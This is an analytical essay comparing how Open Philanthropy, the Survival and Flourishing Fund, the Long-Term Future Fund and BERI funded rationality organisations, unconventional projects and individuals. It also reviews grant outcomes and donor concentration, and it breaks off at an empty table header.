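Up to the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $2.41 million in general support. The three smaller funders' listed grants to CFAR come to $2.95 million. The true figure could be about $3.6 million, because BERI paid CFAR $1.7 million in total and its listed grants include only $1 million of that, including $100,000 for LessWrong. MIRI, by contrast, got far more from Open Philanthropy than from the other three.

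Both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported CFAR, but about 85% of the money SFF lists for CFAR came after Open Philanthropy's last general grant. By 2021, SFF was supporting CFAR without any new general grant from Open Philanthropy.

SFF gave CFAR $110,000 in 2019 and $1,207,000 in early 2021, about 12% of the round each time. The grant grew because SFF's donors were giving away far more money, so the increase doesn't show that SFF had come to favour CFAR more. CFAR does not appear in two of the six rounds.

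CFAR was therefore one of the organisations that the funders supported together, with Open Philanthropy first. The smaller funders mattered more to CFAR than to MIRI, especially after February 2020.

### LessWrong and Lightcone

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February or March 2018 | BERI | $100,000 |
| 2019, third quarter | SFF | $260,000 |
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $300,000 |
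| 2020, first half | SFF | $430,000 |
| May 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $460,000 |
| 2021, first half | SFF | $1,055,000 |
| 2021, second half | SFF | $880,000 |
| September 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $4,500,000 over two years |

LessWrong is the best example of an organisation that the smaller funders backed first. BERI paid for some of the development of LessWrong 2.0 about two years before Open Philanthropy's first direct grant, which Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support* dates to April 2020. SFF also funded LessWrong in 2019.

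By the end of 2021, BERI and SFF had together given LessWrong $2.73 million, and Open Philanthropy had given it $760,000. Most of the smaller funders' money was Tallinn's, but in late 2021 the Casey and Family Foundation gave $500,000 of the $880,000 that SFF listed. This was the foundation's only grant on SFF's list for those years.

Open Philanthropy can't have objected to the rationality community as such, because it wrote that its first grant to Lightcone would support LessWrong.com and the team's work on other "rationalist and effective altruism community websites and projects". Its two grants to Lightcone in 2022 totalled $4.5 million, considerably more than SFF had recommended for Lightcone over the previous three years.

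LessWrong may have been too new in 2018 for a funder that prefers to see a project working, since the site was still under development. BERI took the risk and gave it $100,000, a small fraction of what it gave CFAR. But a preference for established projects doesn't explain why SFF still gave LessWrong so much more than Open Philanthropy did in 2021, when the site had been running for years.

By October 2023 Open Philanthropy was willing to fund LessWrong but was ending its support for some of Lightcone's other work. According to Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)*, $2.59 million of that month's support was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work, meaning a last payment to an organisation or project that a funder intends to stop supporting. This was before Good Ventures withdrew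 from some areas of giving altogether in 2024.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 and 2021 grants also resolve most of the uncertainty about how much its recipients overlapped with SFF's. They show that both funders supported LessWrong directly, which means about 40% of SFF's dollars went to recipients that Open Philanthropy also funded.

### A difference in how much

Open Philanthropy and SFF differed most clearly in the share of their money that went to CFAR and LessWrong. The two organisations received 16% of the money SFF recommended from 2019 to 2021, but only about 0.6% of Open Philanthropy's estimated spending on AI risk, biosecurity and the longtermist community from 2017 to 2021. Including Open Philanthropy's known grants for summer programmes in those years raises its share to roughly 1%.

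The estimates of Open Philanthropy's spending are rough, but no plausible error in them would account for a gap that large. There was no similar gap in funding for MIRI.

Some of the gap is due to Open Philanthropy's larger budget. CFAR and LessWrong could probably not have made good use of 16% of it, which would have been more than $10 million a year. Comparing dollar amounts is fairer, and the smaller funders still gave more. BERI, the LTFF and SFF gave the two organisations at least $5.7 million by the end of 2021, compared with $3.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

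This is better evidence of a difference in priorities than the funders' grants to MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought both organisations worth supporting, but the smaller funders, especially Tallinn, thought they should get considerably more money.

### SPARC and ESPR

Open Philanthropy is the only one of the four funders known to have given either SPARC or ESPR, both rationality camps for teenagers, a grant of its own before 2022.

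Open Philanthropy gave $304,000 for SPARC in May 2016. Its *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* divides this into $137,000 for 2016 and $167,000 for 2017. Open Philanthropy gave another $560,000 in January 2018, alongside its general grant to CFAR.

Open Philanthropy first supported ESPR in May 2017, less than a year after its first general grant to CFAR. Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support* records a later grant of $510,000 over two years, made after the programme had separated from CFAR. ESPR takes students aged 16 to 19 and is partly modelled on SPARC. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave it a further $4,715,000, slightly more than it gave Lightcone that year.

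SFF recommended no grants for either programme by name from 2019 to 2021. CFAR could have spent some of its unrestricted money on SPARC, so the smaller funders may have helped fund it indirectly, but they didn't choose to support it separately.

Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, considered SPARC and ESPR among the most cost-effective ways to interest excellent people in work relevant to the long-term future. In August 2019 the fund gave $23,000 to Stag Lynn, who had helped both programmes find strong participants and had suggested changes to the curriculum. The most likely reason the LTFF didn't fund the programmes themselves is that Open Philanthropy was already paying for them, so they had little reason to apply elsewhere.

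The LTFF did support a smaller programme, the Cambridge Summer Programme in Applied Reasoning. It gave $26,300 in January 2020 and $32,660 that November, together less than a fifth of Open Philanthropy's first grant to SPARC. In this case, the LTFF may have been doing similar work to Open Philanthropy on a smaller scale.

### Harry Potter for olympiad contestants

The LTFF's most controversial recommendation in this area was also aimed at gifted teenagers. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a very long fan fiction by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. Many people discovered the rationality community by reading it.

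In early 2019 Mikhail Yagudin asked for $28,000 to give printed copies to contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg. The organisers had agreed orally to hand them out as prizes. About 650 people were to receive a copy, at $43 each.

Habryka gave three reasons for the grant. He thought the book taught scientific and quantitative thinking in an engaging way, based on the effects he had seen on readers and his own views about teaching rationality. He thought olympiad contestants were an excellent audience because they were very able and had not yet made many of their big life decisions. He had also visited SPARC events, where he found similar students ambitious, altruistic and eager to improve their thinking.

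The third part concerned the team, and Habryka called it the weakest. He didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. But Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC and with the people who had successfully printed the book in Russian, and Habryka thought little could go wrong.

The main objection was that there was too little evidence for such a grant. One critic noted that effective altruists claim to use evidence and careful analysis to find the best ways to help. If the aim was to recruit olympiad contestants to effective altruism, there were cheaper books that were actually about it, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. If the aim was to teach reasoning, winners of mathematics competitions seemed to need it less than almost anyone. The critic also disliked that the applicants had made promises to the organisers before they had the money.

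Other readers worried that contestants who disliked the book might come to dislike effective altruism too. Habryka replied that the books would come with a leaflet for SPARC and ESPR and would not mention effective altruism, and that many contestants already knew the book. Some might end up disliking CFAR, but he thought it would gain more from a few very enthusiastic readers than it would lose from others' mild dislike. Another reader thought the giveaway itself was harmless but that publishing the grant was dangerous.

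Habryka's argument about reasoning was more convincing than the critic's, because someone can be excellent at competition problems and still choose a career carelessly. His reply about reputation also partly answers the complaint that the book had little to do with effective altruism, since he didn't want the gift to advertise the movement. The critic was right that nobody had compared the gift with cheaper alternatives. Habryka's evidence about the book came from readers he had observed, and he was much more likely to meet people who loved it.

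At $43 a copy, the project didn't need a high success rate. If one contestant in 650 later took up useful work on AI because of the book, the cost per recruit would be $28,000, slightly less than the $30,000 the LTFF gave each of several individuals in the same round. If nobody did, the books were just a generous prize. Asking contestants a few years later what they were doing, and comparing them with contestants from years without free books, might have given a rough estimate of the books' effect.

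EA Funds reported that a private donor paid for the books instead, so the argument didn't affect the LTFF's spending. The recommendation is good evidence that the managers would support things Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't. But since someone else was ready to pay for this project within weeks, it does little to show that such projects depended on the LTFF.

### REACH and the Moscow hub

REACH got little from any of the large longtermist funders. The only grant that is easy to find is $5,000 in November 2018 from the LTFF's sister fund for the effective altruism community, then called the EA Meta Fund. Neither the LTFF nor SFF lists a grant to REACH before 2022, and there is no known grant from Open Philanthropy. The list of BERI's grants ends in April 2018, so BERI could have funded REACH after that.

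In April 2018, BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative, with Anna Salamon of CFAR as its volunteer manager. According to Timelines Wiki, the announcement didn't mention any specific plans.

In April 2019 the LTFF gave $50,000 to the team behind Kocherga, a community space in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. This was ten times what the Meta Fund had given REACH. The team needed help with running costs until the space could support itself. Habryka thought the application suited the Meta Fund slightly better, but the Meta Fund had turned it down, so the LTFF funded it.

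Kocherga is the clearest case here of an organisation that only a smaller funder backed, since none of the other three funders is known to have supported it. Habryka described it as the only promising project building this kind of infrastructure in Russia. He liked the group's emphasis on good judgement and worried that closer ties to effective altruism might weaken that emphasis. He knew of no major ideas or unusually talented people that had come out of the group, though he thought the language barrier might be why. Before making more grants of this kind, he wanted to talk to the organisers and learn more about the Russian community.

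## Grants to unconventional projects and individuals

A grant counts as unconventional here if Open Philanthropy is not known to have funded the recipient before 2022 and the recipient's aim or method lay outside Open Philanthropy's published priorities. This rule depends less on personal taste than choosing grants that sound odd.

About four in five of SFF's recipients had no known grant from Open Philanthropy. But many of them studied AI policy or trained AI safety researchers, and Open Philanthropy was funding other organisations to do the same.

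It is hard to judge which projects were unconventional by Open Philanthropy's standards, because it had so many priorities. Good Ventures lists 2021 grants for malaria vaccines, housing reform and research on Alzheimer's disease. A project can therefore look unusual for an existential risk fund and still resemble something Open Philanthropy was supporting in another cause area.

### SFF's clearest cases

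| Recipient | Work | SFF grants, 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Topos Institute | Applying category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and fit together | $895,000 |
| New Science | Building new institutions for basic research in biology | $698,000 |
| Longevity Research Institute | Testing whether treatments lengthen animals' lives | $300,000 |
| Median Group | Independent research, partly on how soon advanced AI might arrive | $268,000 |
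| Charter Cities Institute | Promoting new cities with their own rules for business | $255,000 |
| OAK (Optimizing Awakening and Kindness) | Meditation | $100,000 |
| Leverage Research | Studying how new sciences begin, after earlier work on psychology | $80,000 |
| Total | | $2,596,000 |

*Sums of listed recommendations, including Tallinn's personal grants from late 2019.*

The Topos Institute received the most money. Tallinn gave it $150,000 in late 2019. At about the same time, the LTFF gave $52,000 for a summit where category theorists would meet experts on human flourishing. Habryka explained that the institute's co-founders, David Spivak and Brendan Fong, were applying category theory to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Several alignment researchers had told him that parts of category theory helped with technical problems. In late 2020 Tallinn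 and McCaleb together offered Topos another $295,000, which SFF listed as "conditional support" without naming the condition.

The Longevity Research Institute got all its money in a single round, the last of 2019. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) announcement, SFF's account supplied $160,000 and Tallinn $140,000. The $300,000 total was the largest of the round, ahead of Ought's $250,000 and CFAR's $200,000.

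SFF's combined list leaves out the $50,000 that Tallinn gave through SFF in the same round to REACH, the Berkeley meeting place. That grant was ten times what the EA Meta Fund had given REACH.

None of the seven groups in the table appears among Good Ventures' listed 2021 grants, and no earlier Open Philanthropy grant to any of them is known. The evidence is weaker for the years before 2021, so anyone whose argument depends on one of these groups should recheck the older entries for it.

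Several of the seven may not meet the other half of the rule. Topos and the Median Group both did work relevant to AI, and only their methods were unusual. New Science wanted to change how biology is organised, and in December 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $24 million to the Arc Institute, another new institution for biological research. Even the Longevity Research Institute isn't so far from Open Philanthropy's interests. Good Ventures' list shows six grants for Alzheimer's research in the last three months of 2021, totalling about $5.2 million. Studying one disease of old age is more conventional than trying to slow ageing in general, but the two share some of the same biology.

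OAK, Leverage Research and the Charter Cities Institute are easier to classify because none focused mainly on AI, pandemics or medical science. They are also among the smallest of the seven, totaling $435,000.

### What share of SFF's money they received

The seven groups received 9.4% of the $27.7 million that SFF recommended from 2019 to 2021. This is the strict reading of "unconventional".

On a looser reading, which adds two organisations that study catastrophic risks other than AI and pandemics, the share rises to 15.8%. ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a nuclear war, received $1,294,000. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank that covers many kinds of catastrophe, received $487,000. Neither appears in Good Ventures' list for 2021. But it is hard to say that their aims lay outside Open Philanthropy's priorities, because its global catastrophic risk category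 covered more than AI and disease. In October 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the Degrees Initiative for work on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet.

| SFF round | Seven groups | Share of round | With ALLFED and GCRI | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | $0 | 0% | $60,000 | 7% |
| 2019, fourth quarter | $780,000 | 39% | $950,000 | 47% |
| 2020, first half | $80,000 | 4% | $220,000 | 12% |
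| 2020, second half | $451,000 | 13% | $660,000 | 18% |
| 2021, first half | $335,000 | 3% | $558,000 | 6% |
| 2021, second half | $950,000 | 10% | $1,929,000 | 20% |
| All rounds | $2,596,000 | 9.4% | $4,377,000 | 15.8% |

A stricter definition that excludes Topos, the Median Group and New Science, whose aims came closest to Open Philanthropy's, leaves only $735,000, or 2.7%. A broader definition could add other small grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to recipients such as the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them, and Milan Griffes, who wanted to study for a master's degree in mental health. Grants to these two total $133,000, so including them would barely change the result.

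SFF's round in the last quarter of 2019 stands out because two-fifths of the money went to the seven groups, and nearly half went to unconventional recipients on the loose reading. SFF's reputation for strange grants may come largely from that round. The share later fell mostly because the budget grew much faster than the grants to these groups. They received more dollars in late 2021 than in late 2019, but the round was almost five times as large.

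The two biggest recipients, Topos and New Science, account for 61% of the strict total. Without them, the total falls to about $1 million over three years for the remaining five recipients, or 3.6% of SFF's money. The share therefore depends heavily on two judgements about what Open Philanthropy's priorities covered, and "roughly a tenth" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

### The LTFF's grants to individuals

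The LTFF's unusual grants were much smaller, and their methods were unusual more often than their aims. In April 2019, the fund's median grant to the 18 recipients other than MIRI, CFAR and Ought was $30,000. Open Philanthropy's median grant for AI safety was more than eight times as large.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000. In the reasons EA Funds published for the grant, Habryka said Miles was the only person he knew in the field who had put serious effort into getting better at making videos, and that Miles presented AI safety as technical problems instead of a political cause. Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views a video. Habryka liked that he wrote for possible future researchers rather than simply seeking the largest audience. Miles had asked in an earlier round for money to make videos with another project, but Habryka was sceptical of that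 project and preferred that Miles work on his own.

In the same round, Eli Tyre received $30,000 for various projects, most of them too small to have their own budgets. He had run workshops, advised newcomers, studied whether mathematicians are disproportionately first-born children, and helped arrange a three-day conversation between two AI researchers with very different views. Habryka thought Tyre was good at spotting useful work that didn't make sense to build an organisation around, and wanted him to be able to hire contractors and pay people who helped.

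Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, a licensed therapist, got $40,000 in November 2019 to spend more time treating people who worked on the long-term future, and to move from Florida to California to be nearer them. Habryka wrote that many people in the effective altruism and longtermist communities struggled with depression and anxiety, and that some avoided therapists they expected not to understand their values. Clients had sent the fund many very positive testimonials through a channel that Pourtahmaseb-Sasi did not control. Of the three grants, this one least resembles anything on Open Philanthropy's list.

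Tessa Alexanian received a more ordinary grant of $26,250 for a one-day biosecurity summit in the San Francisco Bay Area, held right after an industry conference. Pandemics were one of Open Philanthropy's main concerns, so the grant differed from its usual ones in size but not in purpose.

By a rough count, about a fifth of the LTFF's spending in August 2019 and a third that November went to unusual projects. The August projects were fiction about existential risk, productivity coaching, a note-taking program called Roam, and a campaign for a type of scientific journal article that reduces publication bias. In November, such grants went to Topos, Roam, the same fiction writer, the therapist, and Jason Crawford, who wrote about the history of technological progress. The rest in both rounds went mainly to research, training and policy.

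Habryka's method of choosing projects helps explain the mixture. In the August 2019 report from EA Funds, he wrote that he could usually choose only among the people who applied, and that he often recommended a project because it was one of the few available of a kind he thought important. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, the fiction writer, was the only applicant who proposed to explain difficult ideas through stories. Habryka counted this in her favour, though he also thought her plans and past work were good. A fund run this way will make more varied grants than one that ranks all its applicants on a single scale.

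The LTFF also deliberately favoured small projects. Habryka saw some merit in an argument by Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer of AI safety charities. Larks argued that donors can assess large organisations themselves, so an LTFF grant to one is a mild tax on donors who gave to the fund to reach projects they could not find.

### How the LTFF could afford to make such small grants

Investigating a grant takes time whatever its size. If checking an application takes ten hours at $100 an hour, the $1,000 cost would be 0.4% of a $257,000 grant and about 3% of a $30,000 grant. It would be 64% of the smallest grant in the LTFF's July 2021 report, which was $1,571 to send Fabio Haenel to a two-week summer school on science diplomacy.

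The LTFF dealt with the problem by investigating small grants less. Asya Bergal deferred to Haenel on whether the course would help, because the grant was so small and the head of EA Funds had a good impression of him. In April 2019, Habryka had been least sure about a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis for self-study. He was comfortable with fewer checks because it was the smallest grant of the round and unlikely to do much harm.

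Fund managers also saved time when they already knew the applicant. Habryka recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house as him, and disclosed that he had no outside evidence that clearly showed Flexman's judgement. Alex Zhu recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn to spend a year building technical skills. Lynn had been living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him, so the August 2019 report included a second opinion from Habryka. Knowing an applicant can be better evidence than an application form, but relying on it favours people who are already friends with the managers.

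Open Philanthropy instead funded many individuals through one programme. Good Ventures lists $1,766,373 in February 2021 for early-career scholarships on improving the long-term future, and $2,260,869 in January for similar scholarships on biological catastrophes. Good Ventures does not name the recipients in either entry.

Some of the individuals Open Philanthropy funded may have been the same sort of people the LTFF supported. In July 2021 the LTFF agreed to pay $27,645 in fees so that Andrei Alexandru, a software engineer, could take a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. According to Bergal and colleagues, Alexandru had already received a grant from Open Philanthropy to teach himself about AI. Comparing recipients' names would probably not reveal this overlap.

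### Why Open Philanthropy's list leaves them out

Open Philanthropy might not have funded a project because it judged the work poor, feared for its own reputation, thought the grant too small to be worth investigating, or never saw an application. A smaller funder's grant would reflect a real disagreement only in the first two cases, because those are the cases where Open Philanthropy decided to avoid the project.

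The best direct evidence concerns the size of organisations, though it comes from the LTFF. In a comment on the November 2019 grants, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy and other funders were unlikely to support organisations with two to six employees because they were too small to be worth the funders' attention. He thought Topos might turn out to be one of these organisations. A reader replied that several medium-sized organisations also got little from Open Philanthropy, or got single grants with no clear sign of what would follow.

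Open Philanthropy had no minimum grant size. Good Ventures lists 2021 grants of $3,000 for a workshop on machine learning security, $5,000 for one person's dissertation research on criminal justice, and $5,915 for a debating championship. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative got $9,931 to hand out copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, a method similar to giving *Harry Potter* fan fiction to olympiad contestants. Open Philanthropy had given the same initiative $1.5 million four months earlier, so it had little need to investigate the recipient again. The time it took to get to know a new small group was probably a bigger obstacle to funding it than the size of the grant.

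This explanation fits individuals and most of SFF's 2019 recipients well, but it fits the large grants of late 2021 poorly. In that round, New Science received $500,000, Topos $450,000 and ALLFED $979,000. All three were well above Open Philanthropy's median grant for AI safety, so a programme officer could have justified spending time on them.

In nearly every case, it is plausible that the group never applied to Open Philanthropy, but this is almost impossible to check because Open Philanthropy did not publish the applications it received. Without an open call like SFF's, a group usually had to interest the right programme officer, and it isn't obvious who that would have been for a meditation charity or an institute promoting new cities. Open Philanthropy might never have assessed such a group's work.

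Open Philanthropy is not known to have said that it avoided any of these groups for reputational reasons. If it did, OAK and Leverage Research are the most likely candidates, since a critic could easily make either sound eccentric. In 2016, Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI's manner had put off mainstream researchers, but it funded MIRI anyway. It also left some grants out of its database because publicity could cause trouble, so concern about appearances could have led it either to refuse a grant or to make one quietly.

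Open Philanthropy also made grants that many donors would have found awkward to explain. In December 2021 it gave $23.2 million to buy an event venue, when a funder worried about looking odd would probably have rented one. The amount equaled 84% of all the funding SFF recommended over three years.

Poor work would be the most important explanation, but there is very little evidence for it. Open Philanthropy published a critical assessment of MIRI, but no comparable assessment of the nine groups is known. SFF's evaluators had doubts about some of the groups, for example about ALLFED's estimates of the chance of nuclear war, so Open Philanthropy's staff could easily have had doubts too. But SFF's evaluators still recommended nearly $1 million for ALLFED, so it is possible to find some of a group's arguments weak and still want to fund it.

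Later grants are slight evidence against a settled objection to these groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor in the earlier period, gave $219,000 to Topos and $562,000 to ALLFED through SFF. These grants came at least five years later and were recommended by SFF's evaluators, so they are little evidence of what Open Philanthropy's staff thought in 2020. They do indicate that Moskovitz found both groups acceptable by 2026, whatever he had thought before.

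| Recipient | Best-supported explanation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF individuals | Too small to investigate one by one | Open Philanthropy paid some individuals through programmes that don't name them |
| Topos, Median Group | Too small, at least until 2020 | Topos was getting $450,000 in one round by late 2021 |
| Longevity Research Institute | None clearly | Its one SFF round was worth $300,000, about the size of an ordinary Open Philanthropy grant |
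| New Science | No application, perhaps because it was so new | Open Philanthropy backed another new biology institute in the same year |
| Charter Cities Institute | No application, or no officer responsible for the subject | Nothing confirms that it did not apply |
| OAK, Leverage Research | Too small, with reputation a possible reason | No statement from Open Philanthropy about either |
| ALLFED | None clearly | Its grants became large, and its subject fitted a published category |
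| GCRI | Too small | Its SFF grant of late 2020 was $209,000, close to Open Philanthropy's median |

The LTFF's decisions can't reliably fill these gaps. Bergal, who chaired the fund in 2021 while working for Open Philanthropy, warned in a July 2021 report written with colleagues that an LTFF grant did not make an Open Philanthropy grant more likely, and that a rejection did not make one less likely.

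Some of the LTFF's apparently unusual choices also look less like disagreements with Open Philanthropy, which later funded similar work. In January 2022, almost three years after the LTFF funded Miles's videos, Open Philanthropy gave Should We Studio $2.32 million for video production, nearly 60 times what the LTFF had given Miles. In July 2021 the LTFF paid $200,000 towards a forecasting tournament on existential risk, run by a team that included Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania. Three months later Open Philanthropy gave the university $275,000 to plan a forecasting tournament.

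The grants to the therapist and the fiction writer have no such counterpart. Even in these cases, the most natural explanation is that Open Philanthropy's staff were not set up to make grants of $20,000 or $40,000 to one person.

### What came of the grants

The most useful public evidence on results is Sempere's (2021) *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which covers the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then, the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere rated 23 grants and left out five others, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

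| Rating | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) met or beat expectations. That rate counts every grant with little information as a failure; if they all succeeded, it would be 74%. Sempere put the rate lower, at 30% to 40%, which is close to the share of dollars that went to successful grants when missing information counts as failure. The grants in the bottom row averaged $48,000, against $30,000 for the others, so the uncertainty isn't confined to the smallest grants.

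The sample probably includes a $28,000 grant for *Harry Potter* books that the LTFF never paid. A private donor bought the books. The rated and unrated grants total $998,650, exactly $28,000 more than the fund paid out in the two rounds.

Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient and mostly did not contact them, aiming to get most of the value of an evaluation for a fraction of the effort. This method favours people who publish. When Sempere followed up on recipients who seemed to have produced nothing, some turned out to have work that was unpublished or hard to find. Sempere kept most of the individual ratings private, because a bad public review might be wrong and could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

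One of the two published examples is Miles, whom Sempere rated more successful than expected. The nine videos he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 before. Sempere estimated the cost at around 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's income from viewers. But views matter only for what they lead to, and Sempere was still unsure whether the videos had produced researchers or donors.

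The other example is Kocherga, the Moscow community space, which Sempere rated as successful as expected. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, said the grant had kept it going until 2020, after which it supported itself. By 2021 it was holding 8 to 12 online events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. The LTFF had reported roughly 100 attendees a week before making the grant. If Matyuhin's account is right, the grant seems to have helped Kocherga survive a difficult period but not grow.

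Sempere also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did considerably better. This counts against career-change grants, which go to people without such a record. A funder could wait until applicants had proved themselves through unpaid work, but would then lose everyone who couldn't afford to do it.

A fund's success rate is weak evidence of whether it took enough risk. If nine of ten $30,000 grants achieve nothing and the tenth does $1 million worth of good, the portfolio is better than one in which all ten grants do $50,000 worth of good, although its success rate is 10% instead of 100%. Sempere found the results intuitively disappointing, but recognised that they might reflect the right amount of risk. Judging whether they did would require an estimate of how much good the best grants did, and the ratings have no category for a project that did a hundred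 times better than expected.

A few outcomes are known without an evaluation. The LTFF gave Roam, the note-taking program, $10,000 in August 2019 and $20,000 that November. Roam's founder then told Habryka that the company had raised money from investors, partly because the fund's support had given it time and security. In July 2021 the fund approved $10,000 for Dan Hendrycks to run a competition for better ways of measuring a population's happiness, but he did not take the money and the project never began.

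*Review of Past Grants*, the best-known review of a single grant, examines the $100,000 that EA Funds approved in July 2022 for Lone Pine Games to make and market a video game explaining the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. In the discussion of the review, the grant's main evaluator agreed that the developer seemed to have done little with the money and called the grant bad in retrospect. The evaluator added that money had been unusually plentiful at the time and good projects very hard to find, so the case is a poor guide to the LTFF's standards in 2019.

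People in the discussion also disagreed about whether a good game would have helped. One cited an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips. It drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days but, as far as this person knew, had no traceable effect on AI safety. Others knew people who had learned safety ideas from it, and one said it had made a later book on the subject easier to understand. The sceptic knew people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos, which is better evidence that the $39,000 grant was worthwhile than the number of views.

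Another participant had looked for evaluations by EA Funds itself in 2022 and found no published assessment of its grants' results, although it had taken in roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants. Recipients sent in progress reports every six months, but these were not public. Participants suggested spending between 2% and 8% of the budget on evaluation, or having recipients fill in a short form and checking a random sample. The LTFF spent $1.4 million in 2020, so 2% to 8% would have been $28,000 to $112,000 that year, or about one to four of its typical grants to individuals.

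There seems to be no comparable scorecard for SFF's unconventional grants or for Open Philanthropy's ordinary ones, so it is unclear whether the unusual projects did worse. The closest measure for SFF is whether it funded a group again. In 2022 it recommended $1,050,000 for Topos, $427,000 for ALLFED, $261,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, $250,000 for the Median Group and $15,000 for GCRI. New Science, the Longevity Research Institute, OAK and Leverage Research received nothing through SFF that year, but its list does not show whether they had asked for funding.

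## Whether the money and the decision-makers were independent

Jaan Tallinn paid for most of the grants that SFF recommended between 2019 and 2021, both the conventional ones and the strange ones. Many of the people who chose grants for the smaller funders had also worked for Open Philanthropy, for one another or for the recipients. So a charity that applied to all four funders did not get four independent opinions or draw on four separate pools of money.

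### SFF's donors

| Source | Amount, 2019–2021 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $23.09m | 83.4% | 0.696 |
| SFF's own account | $3.10m | 11.2% | 0.013 |
| Jed McCaleb | $0.99m | 3.6% | 0.001 |
| The Casey and Family Foundation | $0.50m | 1.8% | less than 0.001 |
| Total | $27.68m | 100% | 0.710 |

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Dividing one by that sum gives an effective number of firms or, in this case, donors:

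N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one donor's share of the money. Four donors who each gave a quarter would have an effective number of 4. SFF also had four sources, but one gave so much more than the rest that its effective number was 1 / 0.710, or about 1.4.

If SFF's own account, which began with Tallinn's money, counts as his, his share rises to 95% and the effective number falls to 1.1. This may slightly overstate his share. The account started with about $2 million but gave out $3.1 million, and it isn't clear who supplied the difference. Counting only the first $2 million as Tallinn's gives an effective number of 1.2.

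The first round of 2020 had the widest mix of donors. Its effective number of donors was 2.5, or 1.3 if SFF's account is counted as Tallinn's.

The index doesn't measure the total amount of money. Without Tallinn and SFF's account, McCaleb and the Casey foundation would have had an effective number of 1.8, which looks better, but the total available to give would have been $1.5 million instead of $27.7 million.

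The index also doesn't measure who decides where the money goes. Only three rounds' announcements give the number of recommenders, which was six each time. More people therefore helped direct Tallinn's money than the index indicates, although he still had the final say.

The same calculation for all four funders together gives about 1.2. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $340 million on AI risk, biosecurity and the longtermist community from 2017 to 2021, and Tallinn gave perhaps $29 million through BERI and SFF. So the smaller funders did little to spread the field's money among more donors. But if Open Philanthropy had turned a charity down, a second donor with several million dollars a year to give could keep it from closing.

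Open Philanthropy also supported BERI's core staff with part of a July 2017 grant, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. BERI announced its grants programme two months later, so Open Philanthropy may have indirectly helped pay the people who ran it, though none of the money was for the grants themselves.

### Who paid for the LTFF

Until 2021 the LTFF probably had the broadest donor base of the three smaller funders. SFF's list shows no grant to it before 2021, and Open Philanthropy made no known grant to it before the end of that year. The $5.89 million that the LTFF gave away up to April 2021 must therefore have come almost entirely from other donors. EA Funds later said that many individuals in the effective altruism community had donated generously.

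EA Funds doesn't publish a full list of donors, so the effective number of donors can't be calculated exactly, but the 2019 figures give a rough ceiling. The unexpected donation of about $715,000 that year equalled 41% of what the fund paid out in its three rounds. If it came from one donor and everyone else gave tiny amounts, the effective number would have been 1 / 0.41², or about 6. The actual number was probably lower, because other donors must have given sizeable sums too.

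The fund gave away about $4.7 million in 2021, more than three times as much as in 2020, and turned to larger funders to keep going.

| Large grant to the LTFF | Amount | When the fund reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, through SFF | $675,000 | Mid-2021 |
| Tallinn, through SFF | $1,417,000 | End of 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | $2,583,000 | End of 2021 |
| Total | $4,675,000 | |

These three grants together almost equalled the total the LTFF gave away that year. The last two add up to exactly $4 million, so the fund may have set a target that the two funders met together. Both arrived at the end of the year, so they can have paid for few of the 2021 grants. Open Philanthropy's contribution may fall just outside the period, since it was probably part of the $7.78 million for two EA Funds that Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* dates to February 2022.

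Individual donors still paid for most of the Long-Term Future Fund's work before 2022. But in the fund's report on its grants of late 2021, its chair, Bergal, no longer thought they could keep up, and guessed that the fund would mainly rely on larger funders from then on. Open Philanthropy is now EA Funds' largest institutional donor, according to EA Funds' *Institutional Funding*, which doesn't give the amounts.

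### People with several roles

| Person | Role at a smaller funder | Other roles |
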